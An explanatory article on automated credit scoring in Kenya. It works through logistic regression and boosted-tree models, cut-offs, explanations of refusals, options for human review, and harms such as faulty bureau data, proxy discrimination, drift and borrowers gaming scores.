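Lenders were using phone data to score borrowers before the current interest in AI. *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Loan Repayment* (2017) reports that M-Shwari, a bank loan offered through M-Pesa since 2012, began with a simple rule based on mobile-money use. That study used machine learning to predict repayment from records of how people used their phones.

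Developers condense these records into factors such as average monthly inflow or the number of late repayments. They could compute hundreds of factors, but the Nairobi teams usually aimed for fewer than 20, and one developer dismissed claims of using thousands as a "PR exercise".

Choosing the factors takes trial and error. A startup that Mwesigwa and colleagues call Moonshot assumed that people who moved a lot of money through their accounts would certainly repay a loan of KSh 500. Only about 20 percent did. The developer concluded that such people often borrowed from five or six lenders at once, did not mind small penalties, and repaid when they felt like it.

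### A simple model, worked through

Logistic regression, the traditional method of credit scoring, adds up points for each factor. A data scientist at one of Kenya's largest banks told Mwesigwa and colleagues that the bank normally uses this method.

If one borrower defaults for every three who repay, the odds of default are 1 to 3, or 0.33, and the probability is 25 percent. The model adds its points as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because any total can then be converted to a probability between 0 and 100 percent.

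Here is an invented model with three factors:

log-odds of default = −1.5 + 1.2 × (late repayment in the past year) − 0.4 × (monthly inflow in tens of thousands of shillings) + 0.8 × (account under six months old)

The late-repayment and new-account factors equal 1 if they apply and 0 if they don't. A late repayment multiplies the odds of default by about 3.3 (*e* to the power of 1.2). A new account multiplies them by about 2.2, and each additional KSh 10,000 of monthly inflow cuts them by about a third.

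Training means finding the four numbers in the formula. A program adjusts them until the default probabilities it computes for past borrowers fit what happened as closely as possible, ideally high for those who defaulted and low for those who repaid. Real scorecards usually also divide a factor such as inflow into bands, each with its own points, so that the first KSh 10,000 of income can count for more than the tenth KSh 10,000.

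Suppose a market trader has made one late repayment in the past year, receives KSh 20,000 a month and has an old account. Her log-odds are −1.5 + 1.2 − 0.8 = −1.1. The program converts log-odds *s* into a probability *p* with the formula *p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*)), which gives about 25 percent. Without the late repayment, her log-odds would be −2.3 and the probability about 9.1 percent.

Before using a model, a lender tests it on loans kept out of the training data. The share of correct predictions is a poor measure of how well the model works. If 90 percent of borrowers repay, a program that predicts repayment for everyone is right 90 percent of the time but useless. A missed default also costs a lender far more than a false alarm, as *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025) points out.

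Lenders look at how well a model ranks borrowers by risk. The usual measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Kenyan lenders often quote the Gini coefficient, which is twice the AUC minus one.

The data scientist who described the bank's use of logistic regression considered a Gini of 0.6 good for a behavioural model and 0.3 decent for an application model, because there is so little data on new customers. A Gini of 0.3 corresponds to an AUC of 0.65, which means that a decent Kenyan model for new borrowers ranks a defaulter as safer than a repayer about one time in three.

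A high Gini does not guarantee a low default rate. A product manager at another bank complained that scorecards with a Gini of 0.80 to 0.85 had led to default rates of 15 to 30 percent. Mwesigwa and colleagues infer that the true Gini must have been much lower. It may have been, but the default rate can't prove it, because that rate also depends on how risky the applicants are as a group and on the score the lender requires for approval.

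### Cut-off, price and limit

That line is the cut-off, the score or probability of default at which a lender switches from approval to refusal. Suppose the trader asks for KSh 10,000, and the lender earns KSh 800 if she repays and loses KSh 7,000 if she does not. The lender breaks even when

800 × (1 − *p*) = 7,000 × *p*

which gives *p* = 800/7,800, or about 10.3 percent. The trader's probability is 25 percent, so the software refuses. On average, the lender would lose about KSh 1,150 on a loan like hers. Without the late repayment, at 9.1 percent, it would gain about KSh 90 on average, and the software would approve.

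With a margin this thin, the model has to get the probabilities right as well as the ranking. Statisticians call a model calibrated if, of every 100 applicants it gives a 9 percent chance of default, about nine do default. If eleven defaulted, the lender would lose money on loans it expected to be profitable. *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction* (2026) notes that credit-model researchers have been focusing more on calibration for this reason.

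The lender could also charge the trader more. To break even, it would need to earn about KSh 2,330, almost three times the original KSh 800. This risk-based pricing can turn a refusal into an expensive loan. But a higher price also makes the loan harder to repay, so the probability of default may rise.

The lender could instead offer her a smaller loan. After its early losses, Moonshot began giving each borrower a loan limit instead of only sorting applicants into likely defaulters and likely repayers. If two people can both afford KSh 20,000, the one with the more worrying history starts with a smaller limit and can work up to the full amount. A data scientist at one large bank said its final score is 85 percent credit bureau score and 15 percent internal score, and that the bank then checks what the customer can afford. A customer who can afford KSh 1,500 might get KSh 1,000.

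A smaller loan limits the lender's loss but does not by itself make a bad risk worth taking. If the possible gain and loss both halve, the break-even probability is still 10.3 percent. Small first loans make more sense as a way to find out who repays. The product manager who complained about defaults estimated that an application scorecard for the Kenyan mass market leads to default rates of 20 to 30 percent, and said borrowers who repay become repeat customers who cover the losses.

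In the invented example, if a trader who repays brings in another KSh 2,000 of profit from later loans, the break-even probability of default rises to 2,800/9,800, or about 29 percent, and the trader with a 25 percent probability gets her loan. The model and the applicant are the same, but the lender now counts profit from later loans. Even in fully automated lending, then, people make an important decision when they choose the cut-off, but they are setting a policy for all applicants, not reviewing any one case.

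### Boosted decision trees

A decision tree sorts applicants into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have repaid late and whether their account is new, and gives each group a number. A boosted model adds up the numbers from hundreds of small trees, built one after another, each trained to correct the errors left by the trees before it. XGBoost is a widely used program for building boosted models.

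Tree models are good at finding combinations of facts that matter. In the invented logistic model, a late repayment adds 1.2 to the log-odds whether the account is old or new. A tree model can learn from the data that a late repayment on a new account is a much worse sign than either fact alone.

How much boosted trees improve predictions is less clear than their popularity suggests. Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026), in *PaMIR*, compared a boosted-tree model with logistic regression on 19 public datasets of loan defaults and company bankruptcies. With the records split at random into training and test data, the boosted trees had an average AUC of 0.785, against 0.725 for logistic regression, and did better on 14 of the 19.

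They then imitated a working lender, which has to score each application as it arrives and can learn only from loans whose outcomes it already knows. The averages fell to 0.753 and 0.717, and boosted trees led on 11 datasets. Logistic regression was slightly ahead when fewer than 300 outcomes were known.

Most of boosted trees' lead over logistic regression came from four datasets on company bankruptcies. In the published results for the other 15, which cover consumer, vehicle and small-business lending, boosted trees led by an average of 0.026 with a random split and only about 0.005 when outcomes arrive late. None of the named source countries is in Africa, and neither model was tuned, so a Kenyan lender might get different results. Still, a bank that uses logistic regression for small loans may be giving up very little.

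Better preparation of the data can also narrow the gap. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) presents a logistic model that represents a borrower's behaviour over time as a continuous curve. The model clearly beat ordinary logistic regression and matched XGBoost, including on data from a later period, and is still a linear model that an auditor can check.

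### What large language models add

Large language models can read and write ordinary text, which makes them useful for the paperwork for larger loans. They are a less obvious choice for estimating default. *LendNova* (2026) warns that such models often give inconsistent and poorly calibrated answers to numerical questions when a user only prompts them. But the studies it cites for this are from 2021 and 2023, so they are weak evidence about current models.

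Reading documents is a more established use. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype, built at Erste Bank in Austria, that checks corporate loan applications against the bank's lending policy. The language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, first extracted the rules that apply to an application's content from the policy's 90 paragraphs. It then checked 11 real applications against 36 of these rules, one rule at a time.

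The prototype correctly marked 11 of the 13 policy exceptions that staff already knew of in the 11 applications. It also found some that staff had overlooked, such as missing collateral. In one of the two cases it missed, the application listed conditions from an earlier loan, and the model couldn't determine which loan they belonged to. It also raised false alarms, but their rate is unknown because Voboril examined only selected findings with an expert. Voboril recommends the tool only as decision support.

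Language models can also draft the credit memo, in which a bank officer sets out the case for and against a loan. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested a similar document, the investment memo, in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*. They had four AI agents write 1,440 memos about 30 companies and compared the financial claims with official filings. The filings contradicted fewer than 2 percent of the claims, but the average memo contained about 54 claims, and 37 to 41 percent of the memos had at least one that was wrong. A credit officer would need to check the figures in such a memo before using it to approve a loan.

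Some developers combine the two kinds of model. *CredWise* (2026) uses XGBoost to estimate the probability of default and adds AI agents that look up supporting evidence for the person who decides. In Kenya, tools like these would mainly suit banks' loans to businesses, which involve long documents, since a phone loan of KSh 18,000 usually doesn't require a memo.

### Explaining a refusal

A lender may have to explain a refusal because the law requires it or the customer asks. This looks easy with the invented logistic model, where the late repayment added 1.2 to the trader's log-odds, her inflow subtracted 0.8, and her old account added nothing. The late repayment seems to be the only reason for the refusal.

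These contributions compare the trader with a person who has no inflow. A lender would do better to compare her with other applicants or with the borrowers it approves. Suppose 20 percent of all applicants have repaid late, 25 percent have new accounts, and the average inflow is KSh 30,000. Among approved borrowers, suppose the figures are 5 percent, 10 percent and KSh 60,000. Multiplying each difference between the trader's figures and the group's by the model's points gives the following contributions.

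| The trader compared with | Late repayment | Monthly inflow | Age of account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person with no late repayment, no inflow and an old account | +1.20 | −0.80 | 0 |
| The average applicant | +0.96 | +0.40 | −0.20 |
| The average approved borrower | +1.14 | +1.60 | −0.08 |

The trader's inflow is low compared with the average applicant's, which makes it a second reason for the refusal. If the trader is compared with approved borrowers instead, low inflow becomes the main reason, even though the trader, the model and the decision are the same.

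Sudjianto and Burakov found the same effect with boosted trees. One simulated applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53 percent of the available credit. When the researchers compared this applicant with a broad group who had narrowly passed, the missed payments were the leading reason for the refusal. When they compared the applicant with passing applicants who had more similar payment histories and used 27 percent of their credit on average, heavy use of credit became the leading reason. An applicant would need to know the comparison group to make sense of a list of reasons.

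**Shapley values.** In a boosted-tree model, the effect of one factor depends on the others, so no factor has a fixed number of points. Suppose such a model gives log-odds of −2.3 to a trader with neither a late repayment nor a new account, −1.1 with only the late repayment, −1.5 with only the new account, and +0.5 with both. Together the two factors add 2.8, more than the sum of their separate effects (1.2 and 0.8).

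The share of each factor depends on which one enters the calculation first. If the late repayment enters first, it accounts for 1.2 and the new account for the remaining 1.6. If the new account enters first, it accounts for 0.8 and the late repayment for 2.0. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, is the average over all possible orders. Here it is 1.6 for the late repayment and 1.2 for the new account. For a model with *d* factors, the Shapley value of factor *i* is

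φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (*d* − |S| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(S ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other factors, and |S| is the number of factors in S. To get *v*(S), the program keeps the applicant's own values for the factors in S, fills in the rest from a comparison group, and averages the model's output.

Each added factor doubles the number of possible sets, so 20 factors give about a million. General-purpose versions of SHAP, the most popular software for Shapley values, therefore use only a sample of the sets, and their results can change from one run to the next.

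*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the reasons vary by running SHAP five times on the same model and the same people with different samples of comparison records. On a large American credit dataset with a neural network, the leading reason differed in 43 percent of the pairs of runs. A more advanced sampling method reduced this to 32 percent. The reasons were far steadier with the same type of network on a small German credit dataset, where the usual leading reason came first in about 96 percent of runs or more. The reasons sometimes changed even when the model was very confident in its prediction, so a lender can't assume that clear-cut refusals are safe from the problem.

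When Hwang and colleagues condensed the comparison records into a few typical profiles, repeated runs gave much more consistent reasons, but the top three often differed from those based on the full data.

Retraining a model can change the reasons too. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 XGBoost models on the same 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, changing only the random starting point. The models performed almost equally well, with AUCs between 0.774 and 0.781. The most and least important factors were consistent across models, but the order of those in between varied. Lin and Wang ranked the factors across all accounts and did not study individual refusals. Their result is still relevant to lenders such as the large Kenyan bank that told Mwesigwa and colleagues it updates its behavioural models every month.

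A lender can tell the applicant what would have reversed the decision, which avoids dividing the score among the inputs. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) defines this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, as the smallest change to the inputs that would alter the prediction. In the invented example, the cut-off of 10.3 percent corresponds to log-odds of about −2.17. The trader would have fallen below it without the late repayment, or with a monthly inflow of about KSh 47,000 instead of KSh 20,000.

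Which change is smaller depends on how the lender weighs a clean record against KSh 27,000 more a month. The applicant may also be unable to make the smaller change. The trader can't undo a late repayment and can only wait until it is more than a year old. Researchers call the steps a person can take to get a different result "recourse", and an accurate counterfactual explanation does not always offer any.

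Even advice that an applicant can follow may not get her a loan. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account who learns that she would need $14,000 to get a loan. She will probably assume that $20,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold after two years of saving. If the model is complex, both assumptions may be wrong. In the invented logistic model, more inflow always lowers the risk, but a refused customer does not know what kind of model the lender uses.

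The lender may also have replaced the model by the time the customer reapplies, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that counterfactual advice can stop working after retraining. Günther and colleagues propose that lenders attach a card to each explanation with the conditions under which it holds. In their example, based on old German credit data, the advice to an applicant is to save 100 marks, with a note on the card that a new job or another dependant could still change the result.

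**Testing explanations.** An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model behaved in that case. Researchers have several tests for faithfulness, which can disagree. Suppose the trader had both a new account and a late repayment. Her log-odds would be −0.3 and her probability of default about 43 percent. The lender refuses her and gives the late repayment as the reason.

One test keeps the stated reason and takes away the others. With the late repayment and an old account, the probability is 25 percent, still a refusal, so the late repayment was enough by itself and the explanation looks good. Another test takes away the stated reason. With only the new account, the probability is about 18 percent, again a refusal, so the decision did not depend on the late repayment and the explanation looks bad. (The actual tests measure how far the model's score moves, and do not just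 check whether the decision changes.)

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that these two tests and a third can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the choice of test should depend on what the explanation is for, and apply this to the notices American lenders must send to refused applicants. By that standard, the test that removes the stated reason seems more useful to a trader who wants to apply again. If she waits for the late repayment to drop off her record and applies while her account is still new, the lender will refuse her again.

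Logistic regression with a few factors avoids many of these problems. Each factor's contribution can be calculated exactly once the lender has chosen a comparison group, and it doesn't change from run to run. Boosted trees may add little accuracy for small loans, so these are good reasons to use the simpler model.

### Where a person can enter the process

An explanation of a model's output can't show whether the data was correct. Kenyan phone companies reassign unused numbers, and an engineering manager at one of them told Mwesigwa and colleagues that a single number could have had six or seven owners. A borrower can therefore inherit a stranger's bad record. If the trader's late repayment belongs to a previous owner of her number, the refusal is a mistake even though the model calculated correctly. A person could discover this if her case is one the lender has people examine.

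There are four main possibilities. The table uses the earlier example of an invented bank with 10,000 phone-loan applications a day and five minutes of work per case. The assumptions are that the software would refuse 4,000 applicants, 1,000 applications fall close to the cut-off, and 80 refused applicants appeal.

| Cases that a person examines | Hours of work a day | Does a person see the trader's case? | Can a person stop a bad loan? |
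|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | 833 | Yes | Yes |
| Borderline cases | 83 | No | Only near the cut-off |
| Refusals only | 333 | Yes | No |
| Appeals only | 7 | Only if she appeals | No |

If the central bank meant to rule out all decisions by AI alone, lenders could satisfy the warning Ngugi reported only by having a loan officer decide every case. This would also give officers the most freedom to depart from the score, for better or worse. Mwesigwa and colleagues heard of people with bad credit bureau records who got loans from savings cooperatives through connections with directors and loan officers.

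A lender can avoid most of the work of human review by having officers check only borderline cases. It might send every application with a probability of default between 8 and 13 percent to an officer and automate the rest. Researchers call a more refined version "learning to defer", in which a system learns from experience when to decide and when to pass a case to a person. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies how to do this when reviewers have limited time and cases pile up in a queue. The approach works best when the model's errors fall in cases where its prediction is uncertain. With a stranger's late repayment on her record, the trader has a 25 percent probability of default, which is far outside the band, so no officer reviews her case.

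A lender that reviews only refusals would review her case and could still approve other loans within seconds. This would be consistent with the warning if it means that software may approve applicants but not refuse them. But the officer needs the records behind the score to find the mistake. An officer with only the score and a list of reasons would see a late repayment and have no cause to doubt it. Even with full information, officers may not make better decisions than the model.

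Appeals need the fewest staff, but they depend on the applicant to spot the mistake. If the refusal notice lists the late repayment, the trader can reply that she has never repaid a loan late. But if the lender compares her with its approved borrowers and gives only the main reason, the notice will mention her low inflow. That figure is correct, so she has nothing to dispute and may never learn about the false record of a late repayment.

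## What can go wrong when a model decides alone?

The trader lost her loan because a late repayment by her phone number's previous owner was wrongly recorded as hers. A loan officer might have believed the same record. One way to tell whether automation causes a harm is to ask whether the harm would remain if an officer made the decision with the same data and at the same price. Many of the harms that Kenyan borrowers complain about would remain. But automation does change how many people a mistake affects and how likely anyone is to notice it.

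### Wrong and outdated records

Credit reference bureaus depend on lenders for their data, and in 2022 the central bank found serious faults in it. On 10 November that year, Matu Mugo, then deputy director of bank supervision, sent a circular to banks, mortgage companies and microfinance banks. He complained of incorrect and incomplete data, late updates and mistaken listings of borrowers, according to Nation's *Central Bank of Kenya chides banks over dubious customer credit scores*. Some institutions gave the three bureaus different data, and some did not report to all three. Others did not warn customers before listing them, or were slow to deal with their complaints.

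Jared Getenga, the head of an association for sharing credit information, said most of the data that lenders submitted was inaccurate, according to The Standard's *Banks on the spot over erroneous CRB listings*. He blamed lenders that reported only to the credit bureaus they knew. Reporting to only some bureaus leaves gaps in a borrower's file but doesn't necessarily add false defaults, so we can't infer from his claim how many people had a false default on record.

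Accurate records can also arrive too late. *Digital Credit*, a paper by the financial inclusion research group CGAP, warned that reporting every 30 days may be too slow for seven-day loans. A person could take four such loans in a month, one after another, before any appeared in a credit bureau's file. Since 2014, banks and microfinance institutions have had to report good repayments as well as bad ones, but CGAP found that they did so inconsistently. A borrower who always repaid could therefore look like someone with no credit history.

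Mwesigwa and colleagues report that by 2020 the bureaus held negative listings on more than 2.6 million people, about 15 percent of whom (roughly 390,000) owed less than two US dollars. Some of these tiny debts came from fees on closed accounts. Regulations from April 2020 stopped lenders from submitting negative information on debts below KSh 1,000. Before then, software that rejected anyone with a default on file would have treated a forgotten bank charge the same as an unpaid car loan.

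The Central Bank of Kenya had already tried to limit lenders' reliance on credit scores before its 2026 warning. In its *Update on the Credit Information Sharing Framework* (2022), it ordered credit bureaus to state at the top of every credit report that a lender should not refuse a loan solely because of the score. The rule does not specify who must make the decision, so software that combines the score with an account balance would comply without any human involvement. A loan officer who opens the report will at least see the statement, but a program that imports only the score will not receive it.

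Bad data harms borrowers at any lender, but a loan officer who mentions a default on the applicant's record gives her a chance to dispute it before the decision. If a model refuses her instantly, she may have to look for the error afterward in the one free credit report she can get each year.

### Proxy discrimination

A lender can treat men and women differently without recording anyone's gender. This is a form of proxy discrimination, which means treating a protected group unequally by using data that correlates with membership in the group. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for loans, and 10 percent of each group would default. If 10 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women share a phone, software that refuses everyone who shares a phone rejects 100 men and 300 women. Deleting gender from the data would not change the result, because the software never used it.

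Some Kenyan developers look for shared phones. Moonshot, the scoring startup, gives each phone an identifier so it can see whether several people borrow on it. One of its staff described a phone used for 20 loan applications from four numbers in ten days, which is a good reason to suspect fraud. But Mwesigwa and colleagues point out that phone sharing is common in rural areas and among poorer people in towns, whom these lenders say they want to serve. The researchers did not measure how many honest borrowers the check excludes.

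Sports betting is a harder case because the heaviest bettors are more likely to default, according to people in the industry. Many young Kenyans bet, so a model that penalises betting will give younger applicants lower scores on average, but a model that ignores it may approve more bad loans.

The most recent fairness audit with Kenyan data is *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026). It covers people in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda and tests a system that combines a readable model with an opaque one. The audit could detect when the system sent people from one group to the opaque model more often. Its method may be useful to lenders. However, the data recorded whether people had a bank account but not whether they repaid loans, so the size of the unfairness it measured can't be applied to lenders.

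To test a Kenyan lender for gender bias, a researcher would need the scores and repayment records of its male and female customers. There is no known study of this kind on a Kenyan bank or digital credit provider.

Jimmie Mwangi, the chief information and digital officer of Diamond Trust Bank, wrote in CIO Africa's *The AI Governance Kenya Needs For Fair Credit Access* that few institutions using AI for credit had ways to detect bias, explain decisions or compensate customers. The central bank's survey, which he was discussing, gives a somewhat better picture, since 62 percent of institutions using AI had taken steps against bias, though a step could be as small as a single meeting. Mwangi wanted compliance staff to question a model's data and assumptions during its design, and regulators to set enforceable standards.

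Mwangi also asked whether AI would reduce human bias or only "repackage it". Kenyan lenders discriminated long before they had models. Mwesigwa and colleagues cite a 1961 World Bank report that found British banks in the region preferred to lend to Asian merchants. The bankers did not mix socially with Africans and so had little idea which of them would repay. A model applies any bias to every applicant, but it is easier to test than a banker. An auditor can run thousands of invented applications through it, changing one detail at a time.

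### Learning only from approved borrowers

A model has little data on the kind of people its lender used to refuse, and its own refusals keep the lender from collecting more. If it turns down traders with less than KSh 15,000 of monthly inflow, next year's training data will contain no loans to them either. The lender eventually discovers wrong approvals when the loans go bad, but it has no repayment record that would reveal a wrong refusal.

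M-Shwari allows a rare comparison of borrowers on both sides of a cut-off. The bank behind it scored customers when they opened an account and gave those below the cut-off a loan limit of zero, but they could qualify later by saving. Bharadwaj, Jack and Suri (2019), in *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks*, found that customers just below the cut-off were no more likely to default on their first loan than those just above it. The bank had at first turned away people who repaid as well as those it accepted. Any cut-off does this to some extent, since a one-point difference in score barely changes a customer's risk. The borrowers from below the cut-off had also shown that they could save, and the comparison doesn't cover customers with far lower scores.

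The Hustler Fund, a government loan programme that began in November 2022, reached much further beyond the usual borrowers. Banks and phone companies run it together. According to an engineering manager at a large phone company, existing credit models excluded most of the population, so the fund's designers ignored betting and account turnover. He told Mwesigwa and colleagues that well under 40 percent of the fund's loans were repaid, compared with about 60 percent of mobile loans in general.

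The poor results could have come from the new borrowers, the lack of consequences for defaulting, or both. If the borrowers were the cause, the older models may have been right to exclude them. But the president had also announced that the fund would not report defaulters to the bureaus, which removed a reason to repay. The manager added that businesses involved in the fund treated it as a political promise.

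A lender can fill the gap in its data more cautiously by approving a small random sample of the applicants its model would refuse. In the earlier invented example, a loan to the trader with a 25 percent probability of default lost KSh 1,150 on average. A test with 200 such loans would cost about KSh 230,000, which a large bank could afford but a small digital credit provider perhaps could not. Loan officers have the same problem, since they also learn only from the loans they approve, but a model applies the same wrong guess to every similar applicant.

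### When the economy changes

A model's accuracy depends on the link between borrowers' data and repayment staying roughly as it was in the training data. If incomes fall or a different kind of borrower enters the market, the model becomes less accurate, a problem called drift.

The share of Kenyan borrowers who had defaulted rose from 10.7 percent in 2021 to 16.6 percent in 2024, according to a national household survey reported by allAfrica. The figures cover borrowers from all kinds of lenders. Mobile lending grew quickly in the same years, especially among young and first-time borrowers, so some of the increase may come from new borrowers rather than from existing borrowers having more trouble repaying.

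Suppose a lender had trained its model in 2021 and every borrower's odds of default then rose by about two thirds, in line with the national figures. The model would still estimate a 9.1 percent probability of default for the invented trader without a late repayment and approve her loan, but her true probability would now be about 14 percent. The lender would lose about KSh 310 on average on such a loan, instead of gaining about KSh 90.

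The lender would have to check the model's calibration to catch the error. The model's Gini coefficient would not reveal it, because the ranking of borrowers stays the same if everyone's odds rise by the same factor.

Retraining helps, but with a delay. Mwesigwa and colleagues report that the large bank had at least 25 models and updated its behavioural ones every month. Moonshot had at least 15 and updated them less regularly, because its team trusted its understanding of borrowers' psychology. Even monthly updates use old outcomes. If a lender counts a 30-day loan as a default once it is 90 days overdue, it doesn't know the final result of a loan made on 1 January until about 1 May.

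In a crisis, lenders may lend less. The *Digital Credit Market Inquiry Report 2021* (2023), by the Competition Authority of Kenya and Innovations for Poverty Action, reports that digital lending in Kenya contracted and the number of lenders fell during the COVID-19 pandemic. Lending less protects the lender from an outdated model, but it also shuts out applicants who would have repaid. There is little public evidence on how quickly any Kenyan lender's model lost accuracy, during the pandemic or since.

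### Borrowers who adapt to the score

Once people learn what raises a score, some will do it just to raise the score. A data scientist at a large Kenyan bank told Mwesigwa and colleagues that customers had realised they could raise their loan limits by using their accounts more. The bank then added other factors to the model to restrict how much account activity alone could raise a limit.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, studied this kind of gaming in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners recruited in and around Nairobi. Participants installed an app that resembled a digital lender's. It recorded more than 1,000 aspects of their behaviour, including when they called and texted and which apps they used, but not the content of messages. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid weekly rewards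 through M-Pesa instead.

In some weeks the researchers paid people to change a single behaviour, for example KSh 3 for each text sent, to see how easily they could change it. Participants found texts easier to change than calls, and outgoing messages easier than incoming ones. In other weeks participants could earn up to KSh 1,000 if the app classified them as, for example, a high earner. Only some of them saw the formula.

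The researchers' theory starts with a person's natural behaviour, *x*₀, such as the number of texts she would normally send in a week. If the formula pays β for each additional text, and changing her behaviour to *x* costs her ½*c*(*x* − *x*₀)², she gains the most by choosing

*x* = *x*₀ + β/*c*

People therefore change a behaviour more if the formula gives it a large weight or if it is cheap to change (a small *c*).

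The standard formula for income paid 0.625 US cents for each outgoing call and deducted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text, because high earners called more and texted less. The estimated cost *c* was 0.591 for calls but only 0.035 for texts. A typical person who knows the formula should therefore make about one more call a week and send about 11 fewer texts, which would make the number of texts a much weaker sign of income.

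A standard model chooses the weights that best fit people's natural behaviour. The researchers designed an alternative that anticipates the response. With a single behaviour, it chooses α and β to minimise the average of

(*y* − α − β(*x*₀ + β/*c*))²

where *y* is the payment that the person should receive. For income, the new formula cut the deduction for each outgoing text to 0.107 cents but kept most of the payment for calls.

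*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports the experiment's latest results. When participants could see the formula, the standard models performed 23 percent worse and the new ones 9.3 percent worse, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points. A lender that discloses its scoring formula should therefore expect to lose some accuracy, but it can avoid much of the loss by relying less on behaviour that is easy to fake.

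The loss may differ in size for real credit scores. Phone use explained only about 2 percent of the differences in participants' incomes, so the app's predictions were poor even before anyone tried to fool it. Participants also kept their rewards, while borrowers must repay loans. But the average weekly payment was close to the size of a typical phone loan in Kenya at the time, so the incentive to fool the app was realistic.

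Gaming the model can be unfair to other borrowers as well as costly to lenders. Björkegren and colleagues estimated that a participant at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could change behaviour 2.5 times as easily as one at the 10th. If loans go to people who are good at raising their scores, applicants with the same finances who are worse at it will lose out.

Some of the changes people make to get loans do make them safer borrowers. M-Shwari raises the loan limits of customers who save, and a 2018 survey in Kenya and Tanzania found that getting a bigger loan was among the top five reasons people gave for saving in digital accounts. Saving KSh 2,000 gives a borrower money to repay with, but giving up texting does not. People try to impress loan officers too, but one officer may see through a trick that fooled another. A trick that works on an automated lender will work for everyone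 until the lender changes the model.

### The same mistake at many lenders

Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 20 percent of the applicants who would repay. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five will refuse about 3 in 10,000 of these applicants. If they use the same score and the same cut-off, all five will refuse 2,000 in 10,000.

Kenyan lenders are somewhere between these extremes. Several rely heavily on scores from the same bureaus for new customers, and lenders can also buy scores from the same startup. Mwesigwa and colleagues attended the launch of a new score that Moonshot and a data company had built from bureau records and phone data. Banks, phone companies and firms that finance vehicles and equipment were in the audience. Moonshot's head of technology said the score was 80 percent better than its competitors at telling good borrowers from bad, but didn't name the competitors.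 If several lenders adopt the score, any flaw in it will affect applicants at all of them.

A single large lender can also have this effect. In 2017, the bank behind M-Shwari held more than half of all loan accounts in Kenya, according to *Interest rate caps, competition, and strategic borrowing*. The Competition Authority of Kenya and Innovations for Poverty Action's *Digital Credit Market Inquiry Report* (2020) found that 91 percent of mobile-loan users in its survey had used M-Shwari, KCB M-Pesa or Fuliza, all bank products on the M-Pesa menu. Only 38 percent had used any other mobile loan. The market may be less concentrated now that the central bank has licensed 256 digital credit providers, but many borrowers probably still depend on a few banks' models.

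The patchy reporting that the central bank criticised in 2022 may have protected some borrowers. If only one bureau has a false record of a default, a lender that uses another bureau can still approve the loan. Complete reporting to all three bureaus would give lenders better information overall, but it would also spread each remaining error to all three. Nobody appears to have measured how often several Kenyan lenders refuse the same reliable borrower.

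### What automated credit has done for borrowers

Mungai's *Causal credit scoring is here and is the future* describes a Kenyan vegetable seller who gets KSh 5,000 on her phone in 90 seconds, without a payslip, guarantor or vehicle as security. Such a loan is possible because assessing one more applicant costs the lender almost nothing. In the mid-2010s, the average M-Shwari loan near the cut-off was about KSh 480, and the bank charged a 7.5 percent fee, or KSh 36. If an employee cost the bank KSh 432 an hour, five minutes of their time would have used up the fee.

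Bharadwaj and colleagues used the M-Shwari cut-off to find out whether these loans helped. Customers did not know their scores, so they couldn't aim to land just above the line. People on either side of it were alike in age, education, phone use and other respects, but only those above it could borrow at once. To measure the effect, the researchers estimated the equation

*Y* = α + β*D* + γ₁(*X* − *c*) + γ₂(*X* − *c*)*D* + ε

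*Y* is an outcome, such as whether a household has a loan, *X* is the customer's score and *c* is the cut-off. *D* equals 1 for customers above the cut-off and 0 for the rest. The two γ terms let the outcome change gradually with the score on each side of the cut-off, and ε covers everything else. β is the effect of qualifying for a loan, measured as the jump in the outcome at the cut-off.

The bank drew a random sample of 6,000 customers who had opened accounts in early 2015 and scored within about ten points of the cut-off. Interviewers reached 4,136 of them by phone between September 2016 and January 2017. Of those above the cut-off, 34 percent had an M-Shwari loan, compared with 21 percent of those below it, some of whom had since qualified. Qualifying raised the share with a loan from any source by about 11 percentage points, from 46 percent. The new loans did not replace other borrowing.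 Few households had much borrowing to replace, since only 6 percent had received a bank loan in the previous two years.

Nearly 90 percent of households had suffered a setback in the past six months, such as an illness, a theft or the loss of a job. Among those below the cut-off, about 68 percent had gone without something as a result. Qualifying for a loan reduced this share by 6.3 percentage points. Households that qualified were also more likely to spend on education, but their savings and assets did not noticeably change. The effects were similar for men and women, although this doesn't show whether the score ranked them fairly.

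The 6.3-point effect is an average over everyone who qualified, including people who never borrowed. In the bank's records, qualifying raised the share of customers who took a loan by 24 points. If the whole effect came from these additional borrowers, the loan kept about a quarter of them from cutting their spending. That is a high share for loans of this size, so the true effect may be smaller than 6.3 points, or some of it may come from other customers who received larger and more frequent loans.

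The study compares people who could borrow with people who could not, and no loan officer made the decisions for either group. The benefits are due to automation only if the bank would not have made such small loans without it, which is almost certainly true given a fee of KSh 36.

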